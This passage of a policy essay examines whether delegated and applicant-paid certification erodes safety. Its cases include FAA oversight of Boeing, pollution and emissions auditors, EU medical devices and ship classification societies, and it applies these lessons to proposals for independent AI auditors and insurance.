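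The Act gives more general protection to people who report safety problems. Manufacturers must run confidential reporting systems that protect employees from reprisal, and must send summaries to the FAA at least twice a year. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar programme for the FAA's own engineers and inspectors, and a ban on paying FAA staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. FAA engineers can also appeal against a design decision and receive a written ruling from a senior official. This process might have helped the specialists who objected to the MAX's rudder cable, but manufacturers can use it too, and no court can review the result.

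Congress also ordered an outside review of the companies that hold an ODA for airliners. The panel had 24 members, including representatives of NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other ODA companies. It could enter a company's premises, interview employees and read unredacted records, but a recommendation needed 18 votes. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against representatives, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. The interference ban may miss these less obvious forms of pressure.

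### The deadline that Congress moved

The Act barred the FAA from approving a new airliner design after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacked. Boeing had hoped to get the smallest and largest MAX models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, approved by then. As the deadline approached, the company reportedly threatened to cancel both, according to American Machinist's *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline* (2022).

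Claims Journal (2022) reported that Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the two models and that some aviation unions warned Congress of job losses. Opponents of changing the rule included the families of crash victims; Sully Sullenberger, the pilot who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River; and Peter DeFazio, chair of the House committee that had investigated the MAX. Congress changed the rule in a 4,000-page spending bill, which The American Prospect (2022) criticised for removing a critical safety deadline.

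The law now exempts a design from the alerting rule if its manufacturer applied for approval before 27 December 2020. In return, Boeing must fit every MAX, at its own expense, with a system that further checks the nose-angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. The original rule would not have applied to the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which the FAA had already approved. Congress therefore gave up a full modern system on the other two models in exchange for a smaller improvement on every MAX.

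The deadlines ran from the MAX 10's approval, so each delay to that model let the existing fleet fly longer without the improvements. This weakened what might otherwise have been a reasonable bargain for safety. The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026. Under the deadlines reported in AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, new aircraft will therefore need the changes from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

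### A door plug without bolts

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, explained the cause in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets, but nobody completed the required record. Someone closed it the next day without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing did not inspect the work because there was no record of it.

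The NTSB's report, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, blamed the failure on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audits as a contributing factor, because the agency had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how it documented removed parts. The NTSB recommended, among other things, that the FAA keep inspection and audit records for more than five years, so that inspectors could see whether a fault had occurred before.

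Some of the 2020 reforms had not taken full effect. The Act gave manufacturers until December 2024 to adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Boeing had a voluntary system, but the NTSB found it was inadequate in the two years before the accident and lacked formal FAA oversight.

The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX from Boeing in 2019, and was still issuing them itself when this aircraft received its certificate. The airline received the aircraft about three months before the accident. So a government certifier with no financial stake in the delivery had evidently passed an aircraft with missing bolts. Its independence did little to help because it did not know that anyone had opened the panel.

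After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month (Michigan Public, 2025). In September 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) questioned whether the agency was overseeing Boeing effectively. The Transportation Department's Inspector General made recommendations on that oversight the same year, and the NTSB's proposals were similar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The FAA said it was carrying out the Inspector General's recommendations.

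### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, a month before the NTSB announced its findings on the door plug. That September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing the certificates for all aircraft of both types from 20 July.

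These certificates cover finished aircraft, not designs. Boeing had lost the authority to issue them for the MAX after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Those dates come from the FAA and are a better guide than a Bloomberg article, published in Claims Journal as *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), which lists the loss among the penalties for the 2024 accident. Boeing stood to gain from regaining the authority because, according to the article, the FAA's trust is crucial to its plans to build and deliver more aircraft.

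The FAA argues that Boeing earned this trust gradually. The agency first returned part of the work, then compared results for eight months and reported "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificate. It will keep inspecting and auditing the factories, and its inspectors can spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they are more likely to catch a mistake such as the missing bolts. The door-plug accident supports the case for earlier inspection, because the FAA's control of the final certificate had not prevented it.

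Critics can reply that the FAA is justifying the change with its inspections and audits just after the NTSB found them ineffective. They can also point out that Congress expanded delegation before the crashes, restricted it afterwards and then relaxed the alerting rule within two years. Officials tend to notice the burden of a check every day, while the accident that led to it becomes more distant. The July decision fits this pattern, but it also fits the FAA's explanation, since a regulator would be right to return authority to a manufacturer whose work had improved. Much of the argument therefore depends on the comparison.

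### How much can alternate weeks show?

The basic design was sensible. Boeing and the FAA certified the same types of aircraft over the same months, so changes in staffing or supplies should have affected both about equally. A large difference in their results would have been a serious warning.

The FAA did not specify who recorded the problems, and the meaning of similar results depends on this. If each certifier recorded what it found, similar numbers suggest that Boeing's representatives were about as strict as the FAA's inspectors. If FAA inspectors recorded the problems in both sets of weeks, similar numbers mainly show that the factories built aircraft of similar quality, and reveal much less about how strict Boeing's representatives were. The agency also published no counts and did not explain how close the results had to be for it to call them comparable.

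Even good counts would reveal little about rare defects. If Boeing certified 200 aircraft in its weeks and one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous fault, there would be about a 67 per cent chance (0.998²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 had it. A careless certifier could therefore easily get through the trial without missing a dangerous fault. Agreement between the certifiers would not prove either right, because both might overlook the same fault.

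Boeing also knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to do well. Its representatives may have been careful because the FAA was watching, so their conduct then is weak evidence of what they will do in five years, when deliveries are late and nobody is comparing results. Unannounced repeat inspections of aircraft that Boeing had already passed would be a better test, particularly if they continued after the company regained its authority.

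The trial also did not test design judgements. MCAS was part of the approved MAX design, so an honest inspector could have confirmed that an aircraft matched the design and let it fly with the dangerous software. The FAA did not claim otherwise, but the results are not evidence that Boeing can be trusted with type certification.

### Design approvals and the June 2026 proposal

The record on designs is more encouraging. When the FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August, after almost a decade of review, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. It also required Boeing to redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. The agency withheld a certificate from a popular aircraft for years. AVweb describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial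 aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. This suggests that the reforms changed the FAA's behaviour, although most of the evidence comes from the FAA and Boeing, and neither aircraft has yet built up a record in service.

Meanwhile, the FAA wants to certify designs faster. In June 2026 it proposed to write frequently granted exemptions and special conditions into its general rules, as AVweb reported. The proposal would also reduce the need for case-by-case findings that an unusual design is as safe as one that follows the rules. The public had until 25 August to comment. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*, noted that the changes would bring American rules closer to European ones and could help Boeing, Airbus and other manufacturers. The FAA says the changes would maintain or improve safety.

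Much of the proposal concerns matters such as cabin layouts, exit lighting and medical stretchers, and some of it is stricter than the current rules. For instance, manufacturers of propeller aircraft would generally have to prevent pilots from moving a power lever below flight idle in the air. A general rule makes sense for a well-understood feature, because repeating the same review wastes engineers' time. But an exception the FAA granted for particular reasons could become the standard even where those reasons do not apply. The FAA could reduce this risk by publishing the safety record of each exemption it wants to make permanent.

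### Telling erosion from justified relaxation

A relaxation is easier to defend if the authority has learned something new about safety than if the applicant has run short of time or money. The authority should have set its conditions before it saw the results, and its evidence should concern the same task it is delegating. Outsiders need enough information to check the decision, and there should be a practical way to reverse it. The three changes since 2020 meet these criteria to varying degrees.

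| Question | Alerting deadline, 2022 | Airworthiness certificates, 2026 | Proposed design rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the change? | A deadline that threatened orders and jobs | Eight months of production results | Repeated exemptions, cost and delay |
| Did the authority publish its conditions beforehand? | Congress replaced the condition it had set | The FAA's announcement gives none | The FAA published a draft for comment |
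| Does the evidence fit the task? | The reported arguments were mainly about jobs and orders | Yes for finished aircraft, but not for rare defects | It depends on the safety record of each exemption |
| Can outsiders check it? | They can read the law, but the bargain is hard to evaluate | Hardly, without counts | Yes, if the FAA publishes those records |
| How easily can the authority reverse it? | Congress would have to pass another law | The FAA can withdraw the authority, and the ODA is due for renewal in 2028 | The FAA would have to write another rule |

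The 2022 change looks most like erosion, even though it improved the older models. The return of airworthiness certificates may well be justified, but the FAA has asked the public to take its word for the most important evidence. Small changes also need to be compared with the original standard, not just with the previous step.

An authority that follows the evidence should sometimes tighten its rules when there has been no accident. The FAA did so in 2022, when it stopped Boeing from certifying finished 787s because of production faults. This is good evidence that the agency does not act only after people have died, but the MAX crashes were still recent. A similar decision after ten years without such crashes would be more convincing.

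## Do certifiers chosen and paid by the applicant give softer verdicts?

Boeing employed the authorized representatives who judged its aircraft. In many other industries the certifier is a separate firm, but the applicant still chooses it and pays its fees. A simple model shows when such a firm would profit from a false pass.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose a certifier tests a system and finds it unsafe. If it refuses the certificate, there is a chance *q* that the client leaves for a more lenient competitor, taking future fees worth *F*. If it issues the certificate anyway, there is a chance *p* that someone finds out, and the certifier then loses *L* in fines, damages and lost reputation. A certifier that cares only about money will issue the false pass when

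*qF* > *pL*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing a certificate has a 50 per cent chance of losing a client worth $10 million, and that a false pass has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and costing the certifier $50 million. Refusing then costs $5 million on average, while a false pass costs $2.5 million. A certifier guided only by these costs would refuse only if the chance of discovery rose above 10 per cent.

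An authority could change this in two ways. If it assigned certifiers at random, a client could no longer leave after a refusal, so *q* would fall towards zero and the certifier would gain almost nothing by pleasing the client. Or the authority could order back-checks, in which someone else repeats some of the certifier's tests to see whether the reports were true. If these raised the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, a false pass would cost the certifier $10 million on average, compared with $5 million for a refusal.

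A certifier can't lose more than it owns, so larger fines can't always make up for a low chance of discovery. If the firm in the example were worth only $20 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 25 per cent to deter it, whatever the fine.

The model also assumes that the certifier has done the test. If a proper test costs *c* and the certifier can skip it and invent the result, the condition becomes *qF* + *c* > *pL*. Suppose the test costs $1 million, the authority assigns certifiers at random and the chance of discovery is 1 per cent. Skipping the test then saves $1 million and costs $0.5 million on average. Random assignment removes the certifier's reason to please the client, but someone still has to check that the certifier did the test.

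Real certifiers may be more honest than this, or may worry more about their reputation than the figures suggest. The best evidence on how they behave comes from a field experiment in India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state's regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their accreditation every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their accreditation for a false report.

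Few people involved trusted the results. Plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Of the 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits, they randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old system.

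The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
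4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit, but in the back-checks 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. An auditor who wants to pass a plant without attracting attention has reason to report a reading just under the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

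The new rules reduced these false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old. The drop therefore can't be explained simply by the new scheme attracting more honest firms. The results also cast doubt on whether the accreditation and rotation rules are enough on their own, because they already applied to everyone.

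The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly through cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution and the increase in the share of readings that met the legal limits were both too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The estimated reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

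The dirtiest plants had the most to fear, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Truthful reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment did not test this directly, because every plant under the new rules received the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

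Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, when the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Among auditors working under the old rules, those who had recently been back-checked became more accurate, presumably because they realised that it could happen again. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, since extra income would have helped a firm do better work at all its plants.

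Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. If auditors are assigned but never checked, a plant can bribe them. If they are checked but the client still chooses them, they can still win business by being known as lenient. Even assigned auditors will not measure carefully if the fee is too low to cover the work. This reasoning about incentives fits the model above, but the experiment did not test it. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not expect the same results.

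The experiment lasted only two years, so we don't know whether auditors and plants would have found ways around the rules over ten. Only about 70 per cent of plants submitted an audit in a given year, although the results held up when the researchers adjusted for this. Still, the experiment compared incentives directly and measured the truth independently, and such evidence is very rare in certification. In 2013 the researchers knew of no government that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

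### More competitors, more passes

The model also predicts that certifiers will be more lenient when clients can easily go elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

New York fixes the price of the test, which at the time was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore could not attract customers with a discount, but they could do so by passing their cars. Losing a customer could also mean losing repair work worth far more than the fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of what garages charged for such repairs was typically profit. Drivers who failed a test were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage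 the following year.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after the researchers accounted for the cars' age, mileage, model and location. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so an extra competitor turned about one failure in every hundred into a pass.

Garages with many competitors nearby might differ from the rest in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should not matter. Some facilities tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. The pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around, did not rise either.

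Competition raised pass rates mainly where cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before the computer completes its checks again. The test allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The stricter procedure apparently limited leniency where fixed prices and licensing had not, by making it harder for mechanics to pass cars that should have failed.

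A stricter limit may have less effect than a stricter test procedure if testers can adjust the results. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

New garages were especially sensitive to competition. Their pass rate rose by about 0.29 percentage points for each nearby competitor, compared with 0.07 for established garages. They had few regular customers, and 40 per cent of new garages left the business in their first year. This is discouraging for any plan to create a market of AI certifiers, because all of them would be new at first.

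But removing competition would not have solved the whole problem. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which used an older type of test, estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The effect of adding one competitor is small by comparison. A garage with no competitors nearby still wants its customers' repair business, and drivers can travel to garages farther away.

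Credit rating agencies, whose clients are far richer, provide some evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

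### Breast implants and the missing surprise inspection

A certifier may look less closely than it should even when it isn't trying to please its client. In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies certify many medical devices. Governments authorise and supervise these firms, but manufacturers choose and pay them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm, to assess the quality system behind its breast implants. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

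TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never ordered a test of the implants or examined the company's business records, which might have shown purchases of the wrong silicone. PIP deliberately deceived TÜV Rheinland, so this was not a simple case of a certifier selling approval. But neither company had a commercial reason to want more intrusive inspections, and European rules did not clearly require them.

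Claims against TÜV Rheinland had different results in different courts. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The patient then lost her case in Germany, but an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In the model's terms, the loss *L* was very uncertain and came more than a decade after the inspections. A certifier deciding how thorough to be this year may give such a loss little weight.

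The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years. A manufacturer cannot apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. These rules make it harder to hide fraud or shop for a lenient verdict, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier.

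The reform also ran into a shortage of notified bodies, and in 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the rules, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates. Manufacturers had warned that useful devices would disappear from the market, a legitimate concern because wrongly refusing a device or delaying it for a long time can also harm patients. But the pressure to relax the rules resembles what happened in aviation after the MAX crashes.

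### Who would choose and pay an AI auditor?

American legislators are now making the same choice for AI. Most of their proposals use independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government would license to assess AI developers or their systems. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the research group LawAI, compares several of these proposals and finds that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier.

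The most ambitious proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a voluntary pilot, in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

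California's SB 813 is now law, although AI Frontiers reports that it failed. The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) at least partly explains the discrepancy. A Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025, its author revived it in amended form in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on 30 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes. He signed a second bill on AI audits the same day, as Ramos reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

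The bill changed considerably before it became law. An earlier version would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 813* (2026), listed Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the source of that version. The final law creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. His office lists no liability shield among the law's provisions.

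| Measure | Status | Must developers take part? | Who chooses and pays? | What does a verdict do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Yes, the largest ones | Typically the developer | Informs federal overseers |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law since spring 2026 | No | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Gives the company some help in court |
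| California's SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in January 2027 | No | McNerney's office does not specify, but IVOs must be independent of those they assess | Provides an independent assessment |

Much may depend on how the agency applies California's independence requirement, because the statute is short, at about 1,700 words in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If the agency only prohibits a verifier from sharing owners or managers with a developer, the developer can still take its business elsewhere after a bad report. Gujarat's auditors were also separate companies from the factories they audited.

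None of the three, as described, requires a certificate before a system can be released. Under a treaty that did, a developer refused a certificate would be unable to release its system, rather than only missing out on a legal advantage. Developers would therefore have more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

### The case for competing verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who has written on the subject with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls this kind of arrangement a regulatory market. Governments set the safety outcomes they want, and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government can hold regulators accountable if they fall short. Supporters make the usual argument for delegation, that most of the expertise lies outside government. They also say that fixed rules soon go out of date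 and that competition would push private regulators to improve their methods.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate entities. Fathom wants independent verification organisations (IVOs) to examine AI models with their own tools, not just confirm that a company has followed its own procedures. Fathom helped draft such laws and so has an interest in their success, but the demand is sensible because TÜV Rheinland mostly assessed PIP's quality system, while the fraud was in the product.

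Competition would keep the accurate verifiers in business if the government could tell which ones miss dangerous systems and withdraw their licences. Otherwise, developers would choose verifiers for speed, low prices and favourable verdicts. New York's regulator could test any garage by sending in an undercover car with a known fault. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 overt and covert audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, and competition still made garages more lenient. The government would find it much harder to learn that an IVO had passed a system that might cause a catastrophe years later.

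Fathom accepts part of this objection. It thinks developers should have no choice about verification where the danger is catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than mandatory certification. It leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a government could use several private verifiers without letting developers choose among them. It could assign the work, pay from a common fund and give more work to the verifiers whose findings proved most accurate when rechecked, so they would still have a reason to improve. Fathom reports that Anthropic's policy framework includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditor. Pooled funding would help only if developers also lost control over who received the money.

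Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 34 audit firms took part in the second year. If only three organisations can examine a frontier model, a developer will meet the same ones repeatedly, and each will know that it may have the same client again. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that these organisations may also sell other services to the companies they assess. For such a firm, *F* includes consulting fees, which random assignment of audits does not affect. New York's garages had the same problem because they sold repairs as well as inspections.

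### Safeguards that leave the payment alone

Most proposals for AI audits try to protect auditors from commercial pressure while still letting the developer choose its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed. It would standardise audit contracts so that companies could not shop for favourable terms, impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and AI companies, and require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. It would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002, and give it the power to revoke accreditation.

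In the model, the last proposal matters most, because it raises both the chance that someone discovers a false pass and the amount the certifier loses if they do. Its value depends on whether the new body repeats audits or only reads the reports. Gujarat's regulator could have read its auditors' reports for years without learning the true pollution levels, which the back-checkers found by taking their own samples. Back-checkers in AI would need the same access to the AI model and the company's records as the original auditor had. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An authority would have to secure the back-checkers' access by law.

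Waiting periods before auditors can take jobs at AI companies could also help, since an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company even if someone else pays the fee. Disclosing who pays the auditors is a weaker remedy, because everyone in Gujarat knew who paid them and the false reports continued.

Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain if the market for audits grew. They still say that researchers should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, which is a fairly strong admission that the other safeguards may not be enough.

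### Would insurers be stricter?

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the hired verifier with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its systems might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price, perhaps using the same experts an auditor would hire. An auditor keeps its fee even if a system later causes harm, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims, so it wants an accurate assessment even if the developer does not.

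This improves on the usual arrangement when harms are fairly common and moderate in size. If an AI system repeatedly gives faulty advice and its users sue, insurers can learn from the claims and charge careless developers more. Competition is also less dangerous here, because an insurer that wins customers by being lenient has to pay the resulting claims.

Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer could charge a $2 million premium and expect a profit, while the public would still bear almost all of the expected harm. Raising the limit would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay, and after a disaster that killed a large part of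 humanity, there might be nobody left to claim the money.

Insurers may not want this business. Some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests. If a government made insurance compulsory and no company would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Developers would then press the government to cap their liability or provide the cover itself, and either concession would weaken the insurer's reason to be strict.

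An insurer can accept a dangerous system if the premium is high enough, and a rich developer may be willing to pay it. A safety certifier is supposed to refuse such a system regardless of what the applicant can pay. Insurance could supplement certification, since an insurer with money at stake would have a reason to examine the certifier's work, but a certifier whose income did not depend on the answer would still need to decide whether a potentially catastrophic system may be released.

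## What happened in treaties that left certification to states and private firms?

A government that licenses garages or pollution auditors can check them itself. Under a treaty, the certifier may work for a foreign state, and a false pass may harm people in a third country who have no say over the certifier or that state. Shipping treaties have long worked this way, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set up a similar arrangement for carbon credits.

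### Who certifies a ship?

States negotiate conventions on ship safety and pollution at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), but the IMO does not inspect ships. The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, must make sure that the ship meets the conventions. Many flag states authorise classification societies to do the surveys. These are private bodies with their own technical rules for hulls and machinery, and a ship that meets those rules is "in class". A society often uses one visit to renew both its own class certificate and, for the flag state, the certificates that the conventions require.

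The shipowner pays the classification society and can move to another one. Owners can also change flags, and a registry that depends on fees has good reason to keep owners from leaving. The government supervising the certifier can therefore have the same motive to please the customer that only the garage had in New York.

### The Erika

The tanker *Erika*, built in 1975, flew the Maltese flag. It belonged to a company in Malta, a Bahamian company managed it commercially, and a third firm handled its maintenance and certificates. Four classification societies had classed it at different times, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*, which complained that owners could "class-hop" too easily. The last was the Italian society RINA.

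On 11 December 1999 the *Erika* was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil when its structure failed in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay. It sank the next day, and the oil reached several hundred kilometres of French coast. According to MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000), the official French inquiry described the hull as a "patchwork of metal sheets" and concluded that the ship would not have broken up if it had been as seaworthy as its certifiers had claimed 20 days earlier.

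Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion in the Erika's ballast tanks and thought RINA should have been able to find it during its 1999 surveys, according to the marine insurer ITIC. The appeal court went further and concluded that RINA's inspector knew the ship was in poor condition, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *Erika Process*. RINA said that it had acted correctly. But it had not gathered information on eight sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems, MarineLink reported. After the accident, RINA officials recommended that classification societies share what they know when a ship moves from one society to another. Unless they do, an owner can leave an awkward inspection history behind by switching societies.

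The oil company Total had also inspected the *Erika* before chartering it, but Total wanted its cargo moved. According to the CML CMI Database, which summarises maritime rulings, the French courts found that a proper inspection under Total's own procedures would have shown that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms.

In January 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, Total, the owner's representative and the president of the management company of causing pollution. It held them jointly liable for €192.8 million in damages, according to *Decision ID* 003491 of the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills. The fines were much smaller, at most €375,000, according to Lloyd's List's *Total, Rina and owner guilty of Erika pollution*. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012, and the final awards came to €203.8 million, including €165.4 million for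 material damage, according to the IOPC Funds (2019).

RINA came close to escaping civil liability. According to the IOPC Funds, the appeal court held that RINA had acted as Malta's agent when it issued the safety certificates and could have claimed Malta's immunity from foreign courts, but had raised the point too late. The highest court thought that RINA was also covered by a convention that normally directs claims to the shipowner, but had lost that protection by acting recklessly. As with TÜV Rheinland, the certifier's liability was hard to predict.

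### The Prestige

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a non-profit classification society founded in 1862, classed the tanker *Prestige* for its whole working life. Judge Livingston (2012) set out the history in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping*, Spain's lawsuit against ABS in the United States.

After the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed stricter rules for old tankers and said the leading societies needed to adopt them immediately. One proposal required two surveyors at major surveys. It took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the last major survey of the *Prestige*, at which no more than one surveyor was present at a time. Another would have made computer modelling of metal fatigue compulsory, but the other societies did not adopt it and ABS did not impose it alone. The opinion gives no reason, though a society that tightened its rules alone would risk losing shipowners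 to the others. An ABS subsidiary sold the modelling as an optional extra, but the owners of the *Prestige* never bought it.

In October 2001, after another tanker it had certified suffered a major structural failure, ABS concluded that surveyors should inspect combined cargo and ballast tanks every year on certain older tankers. It had not put this into practice by May 2002, when a surveyor passed the *Prestige* at its final annual survey without inspecting the tank where the damage later began. The hull failed on 13 November and the ship sank six days later.

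ABS had earlier warnings about the *Prestige*. In 1997 it put the ship on an internal watch list, along with other ships that port authorities had detained more than once. In 1998 one of its surveyors recommended downgrading the listed condition of some ballast tanks so that they would be examined annually. Before the *Prestige* sank, ABS had also promised to review the records of 900 ships over 20 years old, but it never did so in any meaningful way.

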